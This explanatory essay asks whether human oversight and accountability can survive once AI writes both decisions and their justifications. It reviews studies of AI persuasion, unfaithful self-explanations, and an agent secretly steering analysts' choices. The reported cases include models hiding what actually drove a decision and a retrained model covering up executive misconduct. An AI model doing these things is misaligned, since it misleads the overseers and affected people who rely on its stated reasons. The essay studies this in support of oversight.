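# Whether human work can stay centred on steering and accountability as AI gets better at justification and explanation

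## What is the claim that human work is moving to steering and accountability?

Many people who discuss artificial intelligence (AI) and employment expect AI systems to take over most tasks, while people direct the systems, check the results and answer for them. Technology companies offer this as reassurance. The 2025 Axios article *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* collected examples, including one from Paula Goldman, chief ethical and humane use officer at the software company Salesforce: "Humans aren't always rowing the boat — but we're very much steering the ship." Researchers have also forecast this change, and many employees think it is how work should be divided.

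The expectation that human work will move to steering and accountability depends on a less-discussed assumption that people will keep supplying the reasons for decisions as well as approving them. AI systems now write those reasons too, fluently and at length, and people often adopt them as their own. It is unclear whether people can keep a role based on judging work and answering for it once AI supplies both the work and the arguments for it.

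### The forecast

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the fullest version of the claim. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet. It is a tool that people can keep under control, and it can transform an economy, but only over decades, because firms and institutions have to reorganise around it. They expect a growing share of jobs to consist of "AI control". Besides approving outputs, this includes auditing systems before they go live, monitoring that calls a person in when something looks wrong, limiting the data and tools a system can reach, automatic cut-offs, and designs that let people reverse what a system has done. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that having a person approve every action would work, since in most settings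 that person either approves actions without real scrutiny or loses out to a less safe competitor.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect human work to involve task specification, or saying exactly what one wants, as well as control. They point out that anyone who has commissioned software from outsiders knows how much of the effort goes into specification. They cite factory work as a precedent. Most jobs before the Industrial Revolution consisted of manual labour, whereas factory workers today monitor assembly lines, program robots and respond to breakdowns, so work has already been redefined almost completely once. They expect market forces to drive most of the coming change, with regulation in support. In slides on the same theme, Narayanan went further and predicted that "most tasks in the future" will be about specification and control.

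This forecast depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that AI will not become meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI. They argue that control is then "much more tractable", especially if superhuman persuasion proves an unfounded concern. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own self-interest, and they object that subjects in existing tests of AI persuasion give up little or nothing when they change an opinion or donate a £20 bonus to charity. The objection is fair as a point about danger, but persuasion that requires no sacrifice matters a great deal for the forecast about work, because a clerk who accepts an AI's reasons for turning down somebody else's application gives up nothing by agreeing. An AI that cannot persuade people to act against their own interests could therefore still convince everyone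 who checks its work.

*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) applies the claim to software engineering, the profession where AI capabilities have advanced furthest. It describes an engineer's job as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). AI compresses the middle layer, execution, but three things resist automation: deciding what to build, verifying and being accountable for the result, and the deep understanding of code and business that both require. Narayanan returned to this scheme in a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, published in the pair's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He estimated that writing code was maybe a third of the job to begin with, and said the outer layers are arguably growing. He compared knowledge workers to crane operators,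 who control the machine that does the heavy lifting.

In the keynote, Narayanan's delivery layer includes understanding one's code deeply enough to be accountable for what one releases. On that view, a job title alone does not make somebody accountable, and a worker who no longer understands the product has already lost part of the role promised in the forecast.

### What developers do and what employees want

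Software development shows the clearest signs of this shift. Fowler (2026) reports in *Fragments* that Annie Vella studied how 158 professional software engineers use AI and found a move from creating things to verifying them. She calls the new work "supervisory engineering work", which consists of directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting its mistakes.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers work for about 40 minutes each with their own coding agents, programs that take an instruction and then plan and change code by themselves. Afterwards each developer drew a diagram of how they supervised. The researchers compared the diagrams with an older model of how people oversee autopilots and industrial robots, in which the supervisor plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns. Much of the model still fitted, but the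 plan had become the instruction itself, and checking finished work had become a separate stage, in which one developer described looking for "the gap between my intent and the result". The researchers also describe a "wait" stage, during which one developer watched YouTube and some set up the next task.

So far this seems to fit the forecast, but Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit threads and found developers passing supervision itself to other agents. One developer had one model write the plan and another criticise it, repeating this until the two agreed. The study included only people who already used agents regularly, and the researchers picked the threads with the most discussion of supervision, so it does not show how common any of this is. It does show that planning and review, the parts of the job that the forecast reserves for people, can also be delegated.

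Employees are firmer about human accountability in their opinions than in their practice. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees. One group of 732 rated the importance of 75 qualities in a human colleague, and a separate group of 802 rated the same qualities in an AI. Nine qualities had a higher relative priority for humans, including taking ownership of the result and sharing credit. When people in the AI group explained why they rated these nine lower, 59% of their explanations were that accountability had to remain human.

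That figure is a share of written comments, so it doesn't show that a majority of the staff held this view. Respondents could skip the comments, and the AI group wrote only 1,753 across all 75 qualities, including comments on high ratings. The group's average ratings suggest a softer view. The nine qualities fall into two clusters, which scored 3.82 and 3.91 for AI on a five-point scale where 4 means "very important". On average, these employees wanted something close to ownership from AI as well, and the categorical view comes from those who explained their lower ratings.

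A separate question was what counts as good practice when a colleague passes on work done with AI. Of the 991 people who gave usable answers, 630 treated reading and checking the work as the minimum. Only 216 went further and wanted the sender to understand the work well enough to explain it and answer for it. People leave out much of what they believe when they answer an open question, so the gap between the two numbers may overstate the difference. The survey covered one technology company, and about a tenth of the 20,000 people invited responded. They described their preferences, which may differ from what they do.

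*What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) describes a focus group of software architects who treated accountability as non-negotiably human. One participant wanted "one human who is accountable and who I can punish". The group also doubted whether individual accountability scales to large systems that AI manages. Wanting someone to punish is a weaker requirement than Narayanan's, since a person can be punished without understanding anything about the system.

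### Three roles in one decision

An invented case helps to separate ideas that are mixed together in these forecasts and opinions. A warehouse worker with a damaged spine applies for a disability benefit. An AI system compares his medical records with the eligibility rules, recommends refusal, and drafts a letter stating that the records do not show that he is unable to do seated work. A benefits officer reads the recommendation and the letter, finds both convincing, and signs.

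Real workplaces come close to this. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes finance jobs in which the AI system made the consequential decision and staff had to explain it to customers. In the healthcare jobs it covers, the AI only made suggestions and clinicians had the final say. The benefits officer's formal role is like the clinicians', since she could refuse to sign. How closely she resembles the finance staff in practice depends on what she does before signing.

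Steering is one of three roles in her office. It means setting the aims, limits and specifications of the work that AI carries out, and choosing between defensible options. The agency steers when it decides how strictly to read the rules and which borderline cases need a closer look. The officer steers when the evidence would support either outcome and she picks one. People can lose this role without noticing. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) points out that an AI can gain influence without doing more of the work, by framing the problem, supplying the criteria or recommending when to stop.

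Meaning-giving is deciding what work is for, why it matters and how to understand its result. Somebody has to decide whether the benefit exists to keep ill people out of poverty or to move them back into jobs, and whether this refusal means that the man is fit for work or only that his file lacks evidence. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of the limits software developers set on AI autonomy, calls individuals "meaning-makers", though mainly in the sense that they look for significance in their own jobs. A person can lose that sense of significance and still decide what the work is for, or keep it after someone else has taken over the decision.

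The political scientist Mark Bovens gives a standard definition of accountability in his 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He describes a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If the warehouse worker appeals, the officer is the actor and the appeal tribunal is the forum. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* breaks the relationship into steps and calls the first, in which the actor gives reasons, answerability. A person is answerable in this sense when others can rightly ask for their reasons, even if the decision deserves no blame. Liability, by contrast, means having to pay, repair or accept a penalty when something goes wrong, with or without fault. The agency might owe the man two years of back payments even though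 every officer acted properly.

### Holding a role, filling it, and deserving it

A claim about one of these roles can be that people hold it, that they can fill it, or that they should hold it. These claims need different evidence, and any one of them can be true while the other two are false.

Suppose the agency prints the name of a junior clerk on every refusal, and the clerk has no medical training and two minutes per file. The clerk is accountable for the refusals but cannot meet that responsibility, and arguably should never have been given it, because managers made all the choices that mattered. Formal assignment of this kind is common. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) lists medical sign-off and judicial decisions as tasks that end with a person where the rules require someone to be answerable. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats whether that person can do the job as a separate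 question, on which the record "counsels humility". *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) proposes that smaller companies using AI agents turn clerks into "process reviewers" and keep accountability with human roles, but it also describes how this arrangement fails when an employee is "formally responsible but practically powerless".

Now suppose an experienced officer who could weigh the medical evidence well works in an agency that lets the system decide alone. She could fill the role but does not hold it. If the system also makes far fewer mistakes than she did, claimants may have no reason to want her back. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) argues that human accountability stays relevant where institutions assign it, even when AI performs the task more accurately, but allows that future institutions may assign it differently.

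The agency may instead have dismissed its experienced officers years ago, leaving nobody able to review refusals. One can still argue that a man who loses his income is owed a decision by a person, and that the agency should rebuild its capacity to provide one. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI in general, describing collaboration between people and AI as a direction that researchers and firms have to choose and build, against a dominant programme of automating human labour. These arguments are about what should happen, so a trend in the other direction does not make them false.

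The evidence from software development is about who supervises now, and the comments from Microsoft are about who should, but neither shows whether people are able to supervise.

### Where the reasons come from

That ability depends on the reasons a person has for signing, and people use "explanation" for two different things. Strictly, an explanation is an account of what caused a decision. A justification is a case that the decision was right or acceptable, whether or not it mentions the cause. Suppose the AI recommended refusal mainly because the man had missed several hospital appointments, a pattern common among rejected claims in its training data. The letter about seated work could still be a sound justification under the rules, but it would be false as an explanation. It would have very little faithfulness, which is the degree to which a stated reason matches what produced the decision.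 An officer who simply distrusted the man could also have refused him and written the same unfaithful paragraph about seated work.

The officer's signature is a separate decision, which she made because she read the letter and found it convincing. When the tribunal asks why she refused the claim, she can repeat what the letter says, sincerely and perhaps well. This meets every part of Bovens's definition, because she gives reasons, the tribunal questions her, and consequences may follow. Without AI, she would have had to work through the file to arrive at those reasons, so the tribunal could treat them as some evidence that a person had thought about this man's case. Now her reasons would sound the same if she had read only the letter. If the AI also writes the reasons, it is unclear what the officer contributes.

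## How convincing are AI's justifications, and do they give its real reasons?

The officer's signature would still add something if she could tell a good letter from a bad one. That is hard because a justification can be good in three ways. It is convincing if its readers come to agree with it. It is sound if its claims are true and give enough support for the conclusion, and it is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the decision. A letter can have any of these qualities without the other two. The officer knows when a letter has convinced her, but she can't tell from that whether it is sound or faithful.

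### Convincing people

Researchers first compared AI and human moral advice by asking people which looked better. In a 2024 study by Aharoni and colleagues, 299 American adults, without knowing the source, rated moral evaluations by OpenAI's model GPT-4 above those written by people on almost every quality. In a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated advice from a later model, GPT-4o, as slightly more moral and trustworthy than advice from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column. These ratings measure how good a text seems, not whether it changes a reader's mind.

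In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured changes of mind directly. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, and registered their plans before collecting data. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The partner was either a person or one of several leading AI models, and nobody told the participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

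AI moved people by about 13 points compared with the control group, more than any group of human persuaders did. One human group consisted of the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another consisted of 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who voted on which issues to argue, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research. The best could win £1,000. A third group came from a British fundraising company and had had a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

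| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Coaching barely helped the debaters. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their effect rose by one point, which could easily be chance. Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies did close the gap. It normally replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way.

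Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by making more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is a correlation between group averages, and slowing the AI changed several things at once, so it doesn't prove that the extra claims made the AI more persuasive. People also don't seem to have been convinced because they could recognise good evidence. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up (the correlation was 0.05).

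In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or with one of 18 fundraisers. The fundraisers' company had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

These results do not refute the forecast in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute as it was worded. The forecast covered only persuasion against people's own interests, and it compared AI with trained people who could work in teams and use simple automated tools. Nobody in these experiments lost anything by changing their view of a policy, and the most anyone could give away was £1, a twentieth of the sum that Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed as too small to count. They also left open how much allowance to make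 for minor human limitations such as limited patience. The experiments give them some support there, because the AI only tied with well-prepared debaters when it was slowed down and lost its advantage in speed and volume.

That defence doesn't help their forecast about work, which relied partly on superhuman persuasion proving an unfounded concern. The concern is now well founded for text conversations between strangers. No benefits agency is going to limit its system to 50 words every minute and a half. The system will send the full letter at once, and the letter can include any number of facts from the file.

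The officer should be somewhat better protected than these participants, because she has the file, she knows the rules, and nobody has told the AI to persuade her. Knowledge did help in the experiments, but only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, and the participants were members of the public rather than specialists. Persuasion also fades with time. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations had disappeared. This fading matters for elections, but it matters less for an officer, who only has to stay convinced until she signs.

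### Standing up to questions

Soundness is hard to measure where people disagree about the right answer, as they often do about what to do for someone in need. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) tested whether an AI model could defend whatever answer it gave, which doesn't require a right answer. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferable option.

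An invented dilemma shows how their four steps work. A hospital sends a claimant's scan to the benefits agency two weeks late, through no fault of his. Under the rules his claim has lapsed, and a caseworker must decide whether to save it by recording an earlier date.

In the first step, the model gives its verdict in its own words. The researchers separate the reasoning it wrote before the verdict from the justification it gives afterwards. Suppose it recommends recording the earlier date because the benefit exists to protect people who cannot work, and doing so would protect one of them.

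In the second step, another AI model acts as a judge and classifies the argument. It chooses from 13 types that the researchers took from the work of the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton and his co-authors, and it can use a longer list if needed. The argument in the example is "value-based practical reasoning", which recommends an action because it serves something worth caring about. Each type has standard questions that a critic should ask, and the judge adapts them to the case. Does a false date conflict with another value, such as honesty? Could the caseworker apply for an extension instead? What about other people whose documents came late?

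In the third step, the defence, the model answers each question. It might reply that an extension would be better if the rules allow one, but that otherwise the caseworker could still record the earlier date.

In the fourth step, two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score every answer and then the defence as a whole. They use three criteria from the philosopher Trudy Govier: whether the claims are reasonable to believe, whether they bear on the conclusion, and whether together they give enough reason to accept it. The reply about an extension is reasonable and relevant, but it might not give enough reason to accept the conclusion, because it doesn't explain why a kind purpose justifies a false record.

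A model that told the caseworker to let the claim lapse could score just as well. The test therefore measures only one part of soundness, whether an argument holds together under questioning, and a high score doesn't mean the advice is right.

By this standard the models did well. Their average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they almost never gave irrelevant answers. The judges recorded at least one outright failure in 18.2% of scorings, but two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for about two-thirds of those. Those two each failed about half the time, and the other seven failed between 1% and 13% of the time. Nearly all the failures concerned sufficiency. The models rarely contradicted themselves, but under questioning they tended to hedge with "might" and "could" until their reasons no longer supported the original verdict.

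This retreat may not be a fault. Somebody who hears a good objection ought to qualify their position, and Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring cannot distinguish a fair concession from an evasion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more likely than the other models to use phrases such as "I think" or "unclear", and it also had the most failures. An officer might well prefer a letter that includes doubts to one that answers every question without qualification.

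Another reason for caution is that the judges were AI models. The two judges agreed in 89.6% of cases on whether a defence had failed, and people reviewed the 352 cases in which they disagreed. Nobody reviewed the rest in the same way, so a weak argument that both judges accepted would have passed. Each judge also assessed its own answers. That doesn't seem to have distorted Claude's result, since GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences at about the same rate as Claude did. Llama's result is less reliable, because Llama often ignored the required answer format and the software then divided its text wrongly before the judges scored it.

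### Matching the cause

Because Henselmans and colleagues had kept the earlier reasoning separate, they could question it in the same way and compare it with the justification. The reasoning held up better in all eight models whose reasoning they could score, though only by about 0.02 to 0.04 on most criteria. They had expected the justification to do at least as well, since a model writes it for readers. Part of the difference may come from the procedure, because a model had both texts when defending its reasoning but only the justification when defending that.

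Each model's justification also used a different type of argument from its reasoning in at least 20% of the dilemmas, and Llama's did so in 42%. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications, while appeals to values were less common in the justifications. In the invented dilemma, a model might have reasoned about what the agency owes a blameless man, then justified its verdict by pointing out that an appeal would cost more than the benefit. A single AI judge classified the arguments, so some of the mismatch may come from its own inconsistency. The "reasoning" for Claude and Gemini was a summary supplied by the company, and OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning.

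A more basic limitation is that this comparison only checks one text against another, and the earlier reasoning may not have caused the verdict either. To find out what did, researchers have to change something in the input and see whether the decision changes.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) turns this idea into a definition. An explanation is faithful if it cites a fact inserted into the case exactly when that fact changes the decision. For each case, a tester inserts a fact and records its influence (1 if the decision changes, 0 if it does not) and its mention (1 if the explanation cites the fact, 0 if it does not). Faithfulness is the correlation between influence and mention across many cases. To test the benefits agency's AI, a tester would add missed hospital appointments to a few thousand files. If refusals increased but the letters kept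 discussing seated work, the correlation would be close to zero. The system couldn't improve its score by listing every fact in the file, because it would then mention the appointments just as often when they made no difference.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran a large test of this kind on decisions much like the officer's. They gave seven models job, loan and university applications in pairs that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's name or the formality of the writing. They looked for differences that shifted the decisions but were cited by the models in no more than 30% of the cases where the outcome changed. In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. It discussed the same debt-to-income ratio both times, treating it as an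 insurmountable problem in the rejection and as outweighed by good credit in the approval. It didn't cite religion in either decision.

Across 2,500 applications, this model approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. The other unmentioned effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 points, and those involving gender or race favoured women and minorities. Because these effects are small, the stated reasons could be adequate for most applicants. But they don't help identify the applicants for whom they are inadequate, since the paragraph about debt reads equally well in both letters.

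The method could overstate or understate how often models leave out factors that changed their decisions. An AI rewrote the applications and may have changed more than the one detail intended. The test also counts a factor as mentioned even when the model calls it irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast ranked as the most open of the seven models partly because it wrote things like "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the factor did change the decision, that statement was false, but the test would still have counted it as a mention.

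Most of those models date from 2025, but other measurements give similar results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models rationalise answers that a biased prompt has pushed them towards. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to work through a problem in writing before answering. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that these are more faithful than other models but far from perfect. In one widely cited experiment from 2025, researchers slipped a hint about the answer into the question, and reasoning models that used the hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a newer evaluation of 12 open models whose faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. The paper also reports that a common form of training, which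 rewards only correct answers, lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without affecting accuracy.

Results also vary with the task. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) studied models deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. It found that their explanations were fluent but only weakly faithful, and this pattern was sometimes stronger when the answer was wrong, which makes it harder to catch mistakes by reading the explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests may not suit explanations that a model gives of itself, since models vary from one run to the next and asking for an explanation can change the decision. These problems are a good reason to distrust any single percentage, though they don't make the explanations more trustworthy.

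The people who train an AI can also influence what kind of reasons it gives. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) gave three small models extra training on everyday rules of conduct, or on cynical reversals of those rules, then presented them with dilemmas about keeping or revealing secrets. In one, executives had interfered with a process that was supposed to be fair. Without the extra training, Llama chose to reveal this, citing transparency. The version trained on the reversed rules chose to report that the investigation had found no issues, citing confidentiality and the risk to the company's reputation. In a sample of that version's rationales, 85% appealed to self-interest of this kind.

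A few lines of standing instructions had effects just as large. When told to be honest and fair, the retrained Llama appealed to moral principle every time. With the opposite instructions, the original Llama appealed to self-interest in 85% of its rationales. These percentages are based on about 20 responses each, and the models were far smaller than the leading ones. One of them, Qwen, still gave mostly moral reasons after the retraining. The experiment shows that whoever configures a system can influence the reasons it gives, but not that any rationale was unfaithful, because the models' choices may have changed along with their reasons.

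Nguyen and colleagues argue that such rationales are still useful. They propose treating them as testimony that auditors can record and compare, because in Bovens's account a forum judges the explanation an actor offers, not the hidden process behind it. This would work well for the self-interested Llama, whose rationales openly included its bad reasons, but less well for a system whose operator had instructed it to sound principled. They also found that the models trained on reversed rules gave the most explicit and consistent explanations, and they point out that a clear, coherent account of a harmful decision is harder to contest than a muddled one. A tribunal would be wrong to take a confident, orderly letter as a sign of careful thought.

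### People invent reasons too

An obvious reply is that human officials have never been especially reliable at giving their real reasons either. The classic evidence comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people have little direct access to the processes behind their own judgements. In their best-known experiment, recounted in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They explained their choices by supposed differences between the stockings, and none mentioned position.

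In a 2005 experiment on "choice blindness", Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Wu repeated this with 50 people comparing answers written by AI, and they missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer which explained that Lucifer's title "morning star" comes from the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, as "specific and accurate".

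People may still know something about their reasons despite these results. Some of Wu's participants missed the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they had kept some memory of it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sensibly suggests that people may be able to report the information they used without having access to the process that used it. An officer can often say truthfully that she looked at the scan, even if she is wrong about how much it influenced her.

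*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares AI explanations to those of brain-damaged patients who sincerely give false accounts of what they have done. It argues that a model produces statistically likely text with no access to the causes it describes. This may be too strong. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to make the smallest edit to a text that would change their own answer, and larger models were much better at it. But a large model might succeed without access to the causes of its own answer, by predicting what would change any competent reader's answer.

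Many models did better than people on Wu's version of the swap test. When they were calmly told that they had chosen the answer they had rejected, nine of the 15 models accepted the false claim no more than 1.5% of the time. But their earlier reasoning was still in view, and when Wu removed it, one model's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Most of the models also gave up their real choice when someone pressed them to.

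The reply is partly right, since a rule that disqualified decision-makers for giving reasons other than their real ones would disqualify most officials. But replacing an official with an AI changes several things.

When an officer works without AI, the person who explains the decision is also the person who made it. If she refused the man because she distrusted him but wrote about seated work, the tribunal can question her, and a careful question may bring out the distrust. When she adopts the AI's letter, she is honestly defending a reason that may have had nothing to do with the recommendation. Questioning her can't reveal that the missed appointments mattered, because she never knew they did.

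A single model also applies the same unmentioned preference to every file, whereas the prejudices of an agency's 50 officers partly cancel out, and a claimant who appeals may get somebody with different ones. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that a shift of three to five percentage points would affect tens of thousands of decisions once such models are in wide use. The operator of an AI system may also be able to change how it rationalises its decisions by editing a paragraph of instructions, which no manager could do with a whole workforce.

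An AI's stated reasons are easier to check than a person's. The choice-blindness experiments worked because the researchers had a record of what each person had chosen. Such a record seldom exists outside the laboratory, and nobody can make an officer forget a case and reread the file with one page removed. An AI system can be given the same file thousands of times, with a different page removed each time and no memory of earlier readings. Developers can also use the results in training, by rewarding a model when the facts it cites are the ones that affected its decision. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, proposes a similar test of whether a model behaves in other cases as its stated reasons imply. If such training works well enough, an AI's stated reasons could become more faithful than an official's.

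The officer cannot run that test from her desk. She has one file and one letter, and reading them more carefully would only help her judge whether the argument is sound. A second AI arguing the claimant's side might expose a weak argument, but it couldn't show which facts had affected the first AI's decision. To find out whether the man lost his benefit because of the missed appointments, someone at the agency would have to remove them from the file and run the system again.

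## Do experts who work with AI still make the judgements they sign?

Researchers can test people who work with AI the same way they test the AI, by changing one thing and seeing whether their decisions change. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial in which the researchers secretly varied an AI agent's preferences and recorded whether professional analysts' choices changed with them.

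The analysts were steering, because they had to choose between defensible options. The trial measured deferral, or letting the AI's preference settle a choice that is formally one's own, knowingly or not. Anthropic ran the trial and makes the agent, Claude Code. Its summary, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), describes the usual assumption that in such work the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. Narayanan's account of what remains for software engineers relies on the same assumption.

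### A coin flip for every choice

All 50 analysts worked with causal inference, the use of statistics to estimate what caused what. Each spent about an hour with the agent on a problem from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidises an advisory service for its members. About 40% of the members had signed up, and the board wanted to know whether to offer the service to every farm or discontinue it. Its threshold was a productivity gain of about 3 to 4%, but it hadn't said how to measure productivity.

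The analysts therefore had to make four choices before they could recommend anything. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time ("difference-in-differences") | Compare their productivity directly, adjusting for other differences |
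| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| How to weight farms | Each farm equally | By how much each produces |
| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

Both options are reasonable for each choice. Yield per hectare shows whether the farms grew more, while yield per unit of cost shows whether the extra crop was worth paying for. An estimate for enrolled farms describes what the service has done so far. An estimate for all members is closer to the board's question, but requires guessing how farms that never signed up would respond. According to 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese press account of the trial, each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points. The threshold is 3 to 4%, so a shift of that size could change the result from success to failure.

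For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, falsify nothing, and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. None of the analysts knew or guessed any of this.

On the four analytical choices, the analysts matched their agent's preference 86% of the time. Because a coin flip set that preference, they would have matched it half the time if the agent had no influence. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to pick an option when their agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. If nobody picked an option merely because the agent opposed it, the agent's preference decided about 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analyst would have picked the same option whichever one the agent favoured. Half of those choices would match the agent's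 preference by chance, which brings the total to 86%.

When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent argued for the other, the analyst switched 60% of the time, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the paper. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate that analysts were 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a position if the agent disagreed with it than if the agent agreed. But most decisions involved no disagreement. The agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

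The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy if their agent favoured it, but a gap that large would appear by chance about seven times in 100 if the agent's preference made no difference. They also seemed more likely, by 23 points, to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate when the agent pushed for it, but chance would produce a gap that large about 11 times in 100. The trial had much less data on recommendations because each analyst made only one, compared with four analytical choices.

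Much of the analysts' final decision was already made once they had an estimate and a threshold. The researchers checked this in an exploratory analysis, one outside their registered plan. Among analysts who recommended either rolling out or discontinuing the service, the coin flips for the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. So an agent can influence whether the farms get their advisory service by favouring one measure of yield, without arguing about the service itself.

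### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

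These answers are weaker evidence of self-deception than they seem. People asked to justify a statistical method normally talk about the method, so analysts who didn't mention the agent had not necessarily forgotten it. The standard arguments for difference-in-differences are also limited in number, and an analyst working alone would have used some of them too, though this makes the near-verbatim repetition harder to explain. The ownership question was about the recommendation, where the agent had the least direct influence, so an analyst who said "mostly mine" may have been thinking of that last step and been roughly right.

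The answers do show that nobody could have detected the deferral by asking the analysts. Turner concludes that asking people to disclose how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. More demanding checks could also miss the deferral. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, a November 2026 post based on interviews with 17 scientists, says that someone who hands data analysis to an agent needs to understand which methods it used, which files it opened and whether others can reproduce the result. Most of the analysts in the trial knew which methods they had used, and could have met much of that standard even though the methods were being chosen by coin toss. KIberblick points out that a reviewer looking for mistakes would also have found none, because neither option was a mistake.

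### Is it wrong to defer?

Research on reliance usually counts two kinds of error: accepting a wrong answer from AI (over-reliance) and overruling a right one (under-reliance). The trial had no right answers, so its analysts made no errors by that standard. They knew the statistics but were new to farming, and an analyst with no view on how to weight farms may sensibly accept a competent suggestion.

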